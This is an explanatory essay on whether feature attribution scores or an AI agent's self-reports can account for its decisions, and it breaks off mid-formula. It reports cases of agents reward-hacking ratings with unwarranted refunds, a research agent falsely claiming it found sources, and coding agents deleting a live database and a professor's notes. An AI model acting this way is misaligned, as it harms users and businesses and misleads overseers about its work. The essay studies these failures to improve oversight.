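# Can feature attributions serve as an AI agent's account of its own decisions?

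## What is being asked when an AI agent must account for a decision?

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task over several steps. It takes in information, reasons about it and acts, for example by using software tools to search a database or send a payment. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and web research, and the people responsible for them often want to know why an agent did what it did. A common answer is a list of the factors in the agent's situation that drove the action. Engineers can compute such a list from outside the agent, with a technique called feature attribution, or they can ask the agent for one. Whether either list can serve as the agent's account of its decision depends on what an account is supposed to provide.

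A customer writes to an online shop's customer-service agent to ask where a late parcel is. The agent refunds the order without giving a delivery date. The customer is pleasantly surprised and leaves a good rating, and no error appears in any log. The agent issued the refund because of a note in its memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations, which records that refunds earned high scores. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a version of this case to illustrate what engineers miss when they examine only failed tasks. They did not run it as an experiment.

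But agents do pick up this habit. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that stored its past conversations and the feedback on them. Its conduct on a set of test queries held steady until round 60, then abruptly got worse. In the ten rounds before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating for it. The researchers also wrote 40 cases by hand, in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with some past experiences in memory and a new query. In more than 60% of them, leading models of 2025 took the action with the best track record even though it harmed the user or the business. Without the memory, no model did so in any case. This comparison is a removal test, in which researchers take something away and run the system again to see whether its output changes.

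Some vocabulary helps here. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its observations, reasoning steps and actions in one task. In Qian and colleagues' notation, the agent receives an observation o_t at step t and produces an action

a_t = π_θ(· | H_t), with H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t),

where π_θ is the language model with its parameters θ, and H_t is everything the agent has taken in and done so far. Retrieved memories count as observations in this scheme, and reasoning steps count as actions. Just before the refund, the history would hold the shop's instructions, the customer's message, the retrieved note and perhaps a line or two of reasoning. Any piece of the situation that could influence the action is a situational feature, or feature for short. It can be as large as a whole tool result or as small as one sentence in a note.

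### What "why" can mean

The shop's manager reads the log the next morning and asks the agent why it did that. The manager could be asking what influenced the decision, how the agent reached it, or what justifies it.

To ask about influence is to ask which features made a difference to the action. In the refund case, the stored note made the most difference. The customer's wording may have mattered a little, or not at all.

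A question about process concerns how the agent got from those features to the action. The agent might have picked up the goal of earning high ratings and worked out that a refund would serve it. Or it might have repeated an action that appears next to a high score in its memory, without pursuing a goal. A list of influences would look the same in both cases, with the note at the top, but the difference matters to the manager because it affects what the agent would do next. If the shop announced that ratings no longer count, an agent pursuing ratings should stop giving refunds, while an agent that copies past actions would probably continue.

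A question about justification asks whether the features were good reasons for the action. Philosophers have long distinguished this question from the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour or justify an action from the viewpoint of a well-informed, impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to favour it and is guided by. The philosophers had humans in mind, and it is debatable whether software has motivating reasons in their sense, but the distinction still applies to software. Suppose every late order qualifies for a refund under the shop's policy, but the agent never consulted that policy. The policy makes the refund the right action without changing the list of what drove it.

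So a feature list answers at most the question about influence, and it can fall short even there because influence is relative to an alternative. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) argues that we should ask why an agent took this action now, given the other actions open to it. The note may explain why the agent issued a refund instead of sending a delivery update. It may not explain why the agent didn't ship a replacement instead; perhaps the shop never gave it a tool for that. If the list doesn't name the alternative, the reader has to guess which comparison it explains.

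Features also change one another's influence. Shao and colleagues kept the agent's memories the same but added an instruction to treat them as references only and to decide independently. The average rate of harmful shortcuts in their cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, because the memories influenced the agent less.

### Where the list comes from

A feature attribution method gives each feature a score for its contribution to an output. One way to obtain a score is the removal test. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate it with a question about the first US president whose text also contains a hint that the answer is B. If M is the model, x the full input and x̃ the hint, the influence of the hint is

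d(M(x), M(x \ x̃)),

the difference d between the model's output on the full input and its output once the hint is gone. For the refund, an engineer would delete the note, rerun the agent from the same point and compare. The agent has no part in composing the resulting list. Qian and colleagues' method, which they built for whole trajectories, relies on a related idea.

A self-report is the system's own statement, in words or numbers, of what drove its decision. It costs almost nothing, and anyone who can type can ask for one. It can also address process and justification, which attribution scores cannot. People already ask for such statements when something goes wrong. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the company PocketOS, along with the backups. When asked why, it answered, "I guessed instead of verifying," according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in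 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that erased a year of the professor's lecture notes and apologized for its "carelessness".

Parts of such answers are easy to check. The PocketOS agent also wrote that it had not read the hosting service's documentation, and a complete trajectory would show whether it had. No log can confirm "I guessed" or "carelessness", because these describe how the decision came about inside the system, and a contrite employee would write the same words.

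The way a language model generates text is a reason for caution. The model generates one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It converts the text so far into lists of numbers, called activations, transforms them through many layers, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Other software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The refund began as a tool call, which the model generated as text and other software carried out. Whatever computation led to the refund took place in the activations.

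When the manager asks for an explanation, the model repeats the same procedure on a longer transcript, which now includes the unrequested refund and the manager's question. Its training data contain many examples of people explaining themselves, so it has patterns to follow. Nothing in the procedure forces the new output to draw on the activations that produced the refund. The transcript alone contains enough information for a sensible explanation, and an outside reader could write the same one. Li and colleagues argue that language models' explanations are often plausible but may have no relationship to the computation that produced the decision.

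A model may be able to consult its earlier computation when it explains a decision. A transformer, the usual architecture, can use activations from earlier positions in the text when it produces a later token. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered these earlier activations in several Claude models and found that some of them gave different answers about whether they had intended a previous output. He stresses that the ability was highly unreliable and that failures remained the norm. An explanation written after the act may therefore draw on the computation behind it or may not, and readers cannot tell which from its wording.

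A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before acting, is a somewhat better account because it precedes the action and can influence it. But it is still a self-report, and Chaduvula and colleagues warn that such traces can diverge from the real causes, especially when tool results, memory updates or retrieved documents largely determine what the agent does next.

### Plausible, faithful, grounded

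Suppose the agent tells the manager that the parcel was very late and that a refund seemed the best way to keep the customer's goodwill. A human clerk might well give that answer, and it is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. Suppose also that removal tests show the agent still issues a refund when the delay is cut from the customer's message, but sends a delivery update when the note is cut from memory. The reply is then false, because the refund depended on the note rather than the delay.

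An explanation is faithful if it matches what drove the decision, and plausible if it sounds convincing. The standard reference for this distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing software. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the term "faithful" to work from 1985 and credit earlier authors with the distinction. They complain that researchers kept conflating the two properties, often without saying which one they were measuring. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the program's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since it carries legal weight and gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

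Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. The manager, for example, cannot tell from reading the goodwill story that it is unfaithful, and only the reruns show that it is. They add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so always loses something. A reply that names the note but leaves out some small effect of the customer's tone would be faithful enough for most purposes.

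One of the trajectories that Qian and colleagues did test contains a plausible false report. A research assistant had to find a particular report and write a training manual from it. Its web searches turned up nothing relevant, but it claimed to have found "alternative sources" and produced the manual anyway. The search log is enough to refute that claim. The attribution scores add where the content came from, because they pointed to the user's own request, which had described the report's main findings in detail.

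A report can also be true by luck. Suppose the agent instead replies that a stored note about high ratings led it to refund the order, and this is correct, so the report is faithful. The model may still have inferred the cause from the transcript, much as an outside reader would. The transcript contains the note, then a refund that nobody requested, then a question suggesting that something went wrong, so the note is the obvious explanation. In that case the model would have given the same explanation just as readily in a run where the note had no effect.

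The lucky report lacks grounding. A self-report is grounded if the internal process it describes also causes it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) draw this distinction by asking both whether a model's claims about itself are accurate and whether they arise from the process they describe. Lindsey states the condition as a counterfactual, that the description would have changed to match if the internal state had been different. His example of a true report that fails this condition is a model describing itself as a transformer-based language model. The model gives this description because of its training and has not inspected its own architecture. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts Lindsey's condition.

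An ungrounded report is right only when the obvious guess happens to be the true cause. That is good enough for this one refund, where the guess was right, but a manager will also need explanations for later decisions, most of all when the cause is not obvious.

Atkinson and colleagues call a report faithful if it agrees with what the model does, which is a weaker requirement than Jacovi and Goldberg's. In their experiments, this means that the importance a model reports giving to, say, the price of a washing machine fits the choices it makes between washing machines. Agreement with behaviour is good evidence about the underlying reasoning but not proof, because an agent that pursues ratings and an agent that copies past actions could behave identically in every test the manager thinks of running. Here, "faithful" has Jacovi and Goldberg's meaning, and "matching behaviour" refers to the weaker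 property.

An account's usefulness to a person is also separate from its accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights show nothing about how the system works. Conversely, a complete and accurate table of scores for several hundred sentences in a trajectory could easily leave the manager with no idea whether to delete the note, rewrite the agent's instructions or take away its power to issue refunds.

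An account of the refund should therefore meet three standards. It should match the agent's behaviour, which the manager can check by changing the situation and running the agent again. If it is a self-report, it should come from the process it describes, which usually takes access to the model's internals to check. A person should also be able to use it, which only a trial with people can establish.

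## What do attribution scores measure, and when do they mislead?

The common attribution methods measure different things, so they can give different scores for the same decision even when every score is calculated correctly. Adding one detail to the refund case shows how.

Suppose two cues might have prompted the refund: the memory note about high ratings (M) and an angry tone in the customer's message (T). An engineer reruns the agent many times with both cues, with each one alone and with neither, and counts the refunds. The two sets of results below are invented. In Case A, the agent issues a refund with probability 0.9 if at least one cue is present and 0.1 if neither is. In Case B, the probability is 0.9 if both cues are present and 0.1 otherwise.

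The two agents behave identically on the customer's actual message and when the engineer removes both cues. But they would behave differently if a manager deleted only the note. In Case A the deletion would change nothing, because the customer's tone would still trigger the refund, while in Case B it would cut the probability of a refund from 0.9 to 0.1.

Each method starts from a function f that converts the input x into one number, here the refund probability. Many engineers instead use the logit, the raw score for an option before the model converts scores into probabilities. The choice of f also determines which alternative the attribution compares the decision with. To examine why the agent issued a refund instead of sending a delivery update, an engineer can let f be the difference between the logits of those two actions.

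### Removing one feature at a time

Leave-one-out attribution is the removal test written as a score, the drop in f when feature i is gone:

φ_i = f(x) − f(x \ i).

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this idea to networks that process language. The researchers erased words, phrases, and parts of the network's internal representation, and measured how the decision changed. Sometimes the decision improved, which showed that the network had been relying on words it should not have.

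In Case A, the score of each cue is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. In Case B, it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. These scores are the right ones for judging whether the agent would still have issued the refund without that one cue. But a manager who sees two zeros in Case A might conclude that neither cue mattered, when removing both would have prevented the refund. The same could easily happen with an agent whose memory holds five notes about well-rated refunds, since deleting any one of them would leave four. In Case B, the scores add up to 1.6, twice the actual change of 0.8, because each cue gets credit for the whole change.

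### Gradients, and gradients along a path

The gradient of f with respect to a feature, ∂f/∂x_i, is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. It requires features that can vary continuously. Words cannot, but a language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can. Gradients take little compute because one backward pass through the network yields them for every feature at once.

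Their weakness is that a function can go flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x),

which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, is to choose a baseline input x′, move in a straight line from it to the actual input, and accumulate the gradients on the way:

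φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1. In practice, the software replaces the integral with a sum, which takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the baseline.

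In the refund example, let m and t be the strengths of the note and the tone, each ranging from 0 to 1. The formula 0.1 + 0.8(m + t − mt) reproduces the four probabilities in Case A, and 0.1 + 0.8mt reproduces those in Case B. When both cues are at full strength, the gradient for the note is 0.8(1 − t) = 0 in Case A and 0.8t = 0.8 in Case B, the same as the leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients average these slopes over the whole path and give each cue 0.4 in both cases.

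Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same output on every possible input receive the same scores, however differently they are built. This is reasonable, because scores that depended on irrelevant details of construction would be hard to interpret. But it means that integrated gradients cannot distinguish an agent that pursues ratings from one that copies past actions if the two behave the same way on every input.

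### Shapley values

Another approach comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Add the features one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change it causes on arrival. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders. With n features in a set N,

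φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N \ {i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

Two cues can be added in two orders. In Case A, the note raises the probability by 0.8 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second. In Case B, these two values are swapped. The note's average is 0.4 in both cases, and the same calculation gives the tone 0.4.

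Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on this formula. They proved that, among explanations that consist of a constant plus one number per feature, only Shapley values have three desirable properties. First, the constant and the scores add up to the model's output. Second, a feature that is missing from the input gets zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score does not fall. Shapley values take a lot of computation. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so the software usually samples them.

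Nothing the manager can do to the note has an effect of 0.4, because deleting it changes the probability by either 0 or 0.8. Another formula of the same kind would give the same score. The total change is 0.8 in both cases and the two cues are interchangeable, so any method whose scores add up to the total and that gives interchangeable features equal scores must assign 0.4 to each.

Shapley values and integrated gradients sometimes disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero for both features and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, which is smaller and so determines the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers acknowledge that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective. However, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues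 formally that methods which satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. So if SHAP and integrated gradients both rank the note highest, their agreement may be due more to their shared axioms than to the agent.

### A simple model of the neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a more experimental route with a method they named LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs no access to the model's interior. The software makes many copies of the input with random features switched off, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Then it fits a simple formula g, usually a weighted sum of features, to the results. It looks for the g that minimizes

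Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where z is one of the copies, z′ records which features the copy still has, π_x(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty takes the form of a limit on the number of words in the explanation. The coefficients of g are the scores.

The scores depend heavily on how much weight distant copies receive. If all four versions of the customer's message count equally, the best-fitting formula gives each cue 0.4 in both cases. As the engineer reduces the weight of the version without either cue, both scores move towards 0 in Case A and towards 0.8 in Case B. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make this kind of fit return exact Shapley values, and criticized LIME for choosing its weights heuristically.

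| Method | Scores of M and T, Case A | Scores of M and T, Case B | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 | Effect of removing this cue alone |
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 | Rate of change at the actual input |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | Share of the change on a straight path from the baseline |
| Shapley values | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | Average effect of adding this cue, over all orders |
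| LIME | 0 to 0.4 each | 0.4 to 0.8 each | Slope of the best simple fit around the input |

One advantage of LIME is that the engineer can see how badly the simple formula fits. With equal weights, it misses all four probabilities by 0.2, and in Case A it predicts an impossible refund probability of 1.1 when both cues are present. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest presenting an estimate of the misfit along with the explanation. A large misfit suggests that the cues interact, but the manager could not tell from it how they interact, because the error is the same size in Case A and Case B.

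A rough list is enough for some purposes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's list for one post was full of words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The researchers then found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and that 99% of those were in the atheism class. The exact scores hardly mattered, because the researchers only needed the list to notice a suspicious pattern that they could confirm by other means.

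### What counts as absent

All of these methods except the plain gradient compare the input with a version in which something is missing, so someone has to decide what "missing" means. To remove the memory note, an engineer could delete it, leave an empty slot, or replace it with a harmless note about the customer's preferred language. Each choice could produce a different score. For example, if the model has never been given an empty slot, the score from that choice may partly measure how the model responds to unfamiliar input.

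Integrated gradients give a score of zero to any feature whose value equals the baseline's, because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero. If the baseline for an image is a black picture, as Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, black pixels always score zero, even when the prediction depends on the dark areas.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, put the main options for v(S) into one notation. The simplest is to replace the absent features with fixed reference values. A second option, the interventional value, is to draw replacements at random from a reference population and average the outputs, whatever the remaining features happen to be. The conditional value is an average over cases that share the remaining features:

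v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The interventional and conditional values agree only if the features are statistically independent.

Interventional and conditional values can differ greatly. For example, an agent might ignore tone and issue refunds with probability 0.9 when the note is present and 0.1 when it is not. Half of the shop's customers have a note, and exactly those customers write angrily. The average refund probability is then 0.5, so an angry customer with a note is 0.4 above average. With interventional values, the note gets all of this 0.4 and the tone gets zero. With conditional values, each gets 0.2, because knowing that a customer is angry is equivalent to knowing that the note is there. A manager who saw the conditional values might tell the agent to disregard angry language, which would not change its decisions.

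Interventional values have a different drawback. Computing them requires running the agent on angry customers without a note, who never occur in the shop's records, and its output for them may not be informative. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional values but then suggest assuming independence to make the calculation practical, which in effect produces interventional values. A report that gives "the SHAP value" of the note is therefore incomplete unless it says how the software filled in the absent features.

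Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution method makes assumptions, and they want researchers to publish those assumptions along with the scores. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that when two methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because the two measure different things. That seems right mathematically. But a manager with a definite plan, such as deleting the note, is in a better position, because only some of these quantities are relevant to that plan.

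### Guessing about nearby behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a large family of methods, a positive score does not reliably show that more of the feature would raise the output, nor does a score of zero reliably show that the feature makes no difference. People often interpret scores in these ways. The paper mentions a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's estimated benefit for patients.

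The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output on the actual input and the average output on the baseline:

Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline distribution.

The baseline distribution may be a whole training set or a single input. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), feature j gets the same score it would get if f_j were the entire model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

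There are two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a range of values around its actual one, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is interested in. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

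Suppose the probability of a refund, f, depends only on how many days late the parcel is. This parcel is ten days late and the baseline is zero days, so completeness forces the score to be f(10) − f(0), say 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One agent with this score might become more likely to give a refund with each extra day. Another might be most likely to give one at eight days and less likely by ten, perhaps because it refers old cases to a human. The score is 0.8 for both, so it doesn't show whether an eleventh day would make a refund more or less likely. A score of zero means only that f(10) and f(0) are equal, and the refund probability could still be changing sharply at ten days.

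The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both. They keep the model fixed near the input and change it farther away, where the baseline lies, until it has the required score. So there are always two models with the same score that behave in opposite ways near the input.

They state the result in terms of a test. A user looks at the scores and decides between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Call the user's worst-case chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true the specificity, and the worst-case chance of being right when the second is true the sensitivity. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its scores,

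specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin instead of using the scores gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The plain gradient, which is not complete, does better on one narrow task, reliably showing whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It concerns what a user can conclude without knowing anything further about the model, and its counterexamples may look nothing like the models that training produces. The problem disappears for linear models, whose behaviour most methods recover exactly. The theorem also requires features with more than a few possible values. A memory note has only two, present or absent, so the contrast between Case A and Case B is a related difficulty and not an instance of the theorem.

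Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think that the problem is not confined to contrived models. The first is a calculation with simple functions of the form ax^n − x, where a is a random number. Between a quarter and half of the time, for a suitable baseline, the score and the slope have opposite signs. The second is a set of experiments on five standard tabular datasets, such as credit applications and wine measurements, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and computed scores for 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and measured how the network's output changed. They used these measurements to check whether the scores correctly indicated if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

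SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The choice of baseline changed the results for integrated gradients, and the researchers saw no way to know the right one in advance. The experiments are evidence that ordinary training does not remove the problem, but they don't measure how bad it is for agents, because all of these networks are tiny compared with a language model.

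They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly, as many times as necessary. For example, one might ask whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. For ten features together, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature, five runs are enough. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together, so a precise question can save many runs.

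For the refund, the precise question might be whether deleting the note would stop the agent from refunding orders to angry customers. The engineer can answer it with a removal test if they repeat each run several times, because the agent's output varies. Adding the two conditions without the angry tone would distinguish Case A from Case B. With 20 cues there would be more than a million combinations, so the engineer would have to choose which ones to test. Each test also takes more compute when the trajectory is long.

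### Rankings that change with retraining

When a company updates its agent, the list of influences may change even if the agent's performance does not. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this change is unavoidable, because no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are correlated. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the higher attribution score for that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features without ties, which is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.

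The proof takes four lines. Suppose that in the training data angry customers nearly always had a note about ratings. A model could then rely mostly on the note or mostly on the tone and perform equally well, and which one it relied on would depend on chance events during training. So the note has the higher score in one possible model, and the tone has the higher score in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say the note. If the ranking is stable, the note also stays first for the second model, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof requires that models with opposite feature orders exist, and they show that such models are to be expected when the features play symmetrical roles in the data.

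Some types of model favour one of two correlated features more strongly than others do. Gradient boosting, a popular method for tabular data, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Once the first tree has used one of the features, the other adds little, because most of the information they share has already been used. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the imbalance averages out.

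In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They give the example of a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If the lender trained it 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP might name income as the main factor in about half of the runs and the debt ratio in the rest. The reason that a rejected applicant receives could then depend on the seed. (Their paper also describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is a mistake, since SHAP has both properties. The theorem limits what a reader can infer from the scores.)

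Most of this evidence concerns tabular models and importance scores averaged over many decisions. It also matters less to a manager who asks about yesterday's refund, because that question concerns only the model that was running yesterday. The result does count against presenting a ranking as a lasting description of how the company's agent decides. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models. This reduces reversals to below 1% and gives interchangeable features tied scores, but few companies could afford to train a large language model 25 times to explain it.

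### Stories built on scores

Even when an attribution score is correct, people tend to infer from it an explanation of what the agent is doing. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested such explanations for agents that had learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Researchers often display these agents' attribution scores as saliency maps, which use colour to show how important each region of the image is.

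In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to open a tunnel at one side so that the ball can get behind the wall. Saliency maps showed high scores around the tunnel, and a popular interpretation was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the high scores should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways in a version of the game with an editable internal state. The scores at the tunnel grew stronger when it moved right and weaker when it moved left. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern of scores. The agent may still aim at tunnels in some places, but the scores depended too heavily on location to support the interpretation that it had learned a general skill.

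In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps gave the player's current score about as much importance as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random values. The agent played worse, and how much worse depended on the kind of change, but the maps hardly changed. Across these tests, the correlation between the change in performance and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. They also found almost no relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, both when they measured the distances and when they moved the enemies closer or further away. From watching the game, they had had the impression that nearby enemies received higher saliency.

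They also reviewed 11 papers that used saliency maps on game-playing agents and found 46 claims based on the maps, 40 of which offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. They recommend treating the maps as an exploratory tool for generating hypotheses that researchers then have to test.

A reader might also take a high score for the memory note as evidence that the agent is seeking high ratings and not just copying past actions. Changing the note to record a refund followed by a low rating would test this better than deleting it, since deletion would affect either kind of agent. An agent that still issues the refund after the change is probably copying.

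### Training a model so that its scores hold

So far, attribution methods have been applied to models that were already trained. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) blame many of the methods' failures on this. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing ensures that the model will respond sensibly when an engineer blanks out part of its input. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to support attribution from the start.

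They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If Δ is the observed change in the logit and Δ̂ is the change that the scores imply, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for some stated tolerance ξ. The second, validity, is that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs that the attribution relies on. Deleting a word and putting a row of zeros in its place violates this condition for most language models, because they have never learned to treat zeros as missing information.

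Steerling-8B meets the validity condition because it is trained to restore randomly chosen parts of the text that a special mask token hides. It therefore learns to treat the mask as a sign that no information is available at that position. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as the change in the logit when the mask replaces a token, which is leave-one-out with a trained baseline. In practice, they compute integrated gradients with the mask's embedding as the baseline.

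The model also sends most of its computation through a layer of concepts, many with human-readable labels. Each logit is exactly the sum of these concepts' contributions and a remainder that the concepts do not explain. This part of the attribution can be exact because the step from concepts to logits is linear, unlike the steps from the input to the concepts. For the same reason, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to linear models.

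The performance loss was moderate. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models ranged from 27.9% to 55.4%. In smaller experiments, the loss from adding the concept layer did not grow as the researchers increased computing power a thousandfold. There is less evidence about the input scores. The four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues track all concern the concepts, and none tests how well the input scores predict the effect of masking a token.

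A trained baseline answers the objection that the altered input is meaningless to the model, but it does not help with cues that interact. Even with a perfectly valid mask, integrated gradients would still give 0.4 to the note and 0.4 to the tone in both Case A and Case B, while the effect of masking the note would still be 0 in one case and 0.8 in the other. Different scores would not solve this. Suppose the engineer wants one score to predict the effect of masking the note, another to predict the effect of masking the tone, and their sum to predict the effect of masking both. In either case, the best pair of scores is wrong by about 0.27 on at least one of the three predictions. To reduce this error, the engineer would also have to report the interaction, for instance by giving the pair of cues its own score.

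## Can attribution explain an action taken after many steps?

In the refund example so far, the memory note and the customer's tone were two separate cues in a single input. In a longer trajectory, features also influence one another. The note might lead the agent to write that a refund would earn a high rating, and that sentence might lead it to look up the price of the order. An early event may therefore affect the final action only through what the agent did in between.

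In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) describe a search agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but did not mention a party. The agent used her name in its next query, which found the answer. Anyone who judged the first passage only by whether it contained the answer would think it useless.

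To find out how common this is, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran an agent on 1,000 questions, then deleted each document it had read, one at a time, and reran the agent from that point. They combined the effects on the final answer, the next search and the number of turns into one score. They also gave each document to a model with no history and measured how much it improved that model's answer. Across 23,322 observations, the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.026, so a document's value in isolation was almost no help in predicting its effect on the run. About 36% of the documents helped the agent but not the isolated model. That share is rough, because a document counted as helpful if deleting it made the run even slightly worse, which can also happen by chance.

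### Deleting a step or rerunning the agent

An engineer can remove the note from a trajectory in two ways. They can delete it from the finished log and compute how likely the refund is given the rest of the log, or they can delete the note and everything after it and let the agent continue from there. Suppose the agent read the note and then wrote, "A refund would earn a high rating." If the engineer deletes only the note, this sentence stays in the log and the refund remains likely, so the note scores close to zero. If the agent continues without the note, it probably never writes the sentence or issues the refund.

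The first procedure measures roughly what statisticians call a direct effect, and the second a total effect, which includes everything the note did through later steps. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, defines both for the agent's own decisions. Mahale redraws a decision instead of deleting it, because a trajectory with a missing step is unlike the input the model normally receives. If Y is the outcome as a number, y its value in the actual run, and E the average over many redraws, then

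direct effect of step k = E[Y | step k redrawn, later steps unchanged] − y,

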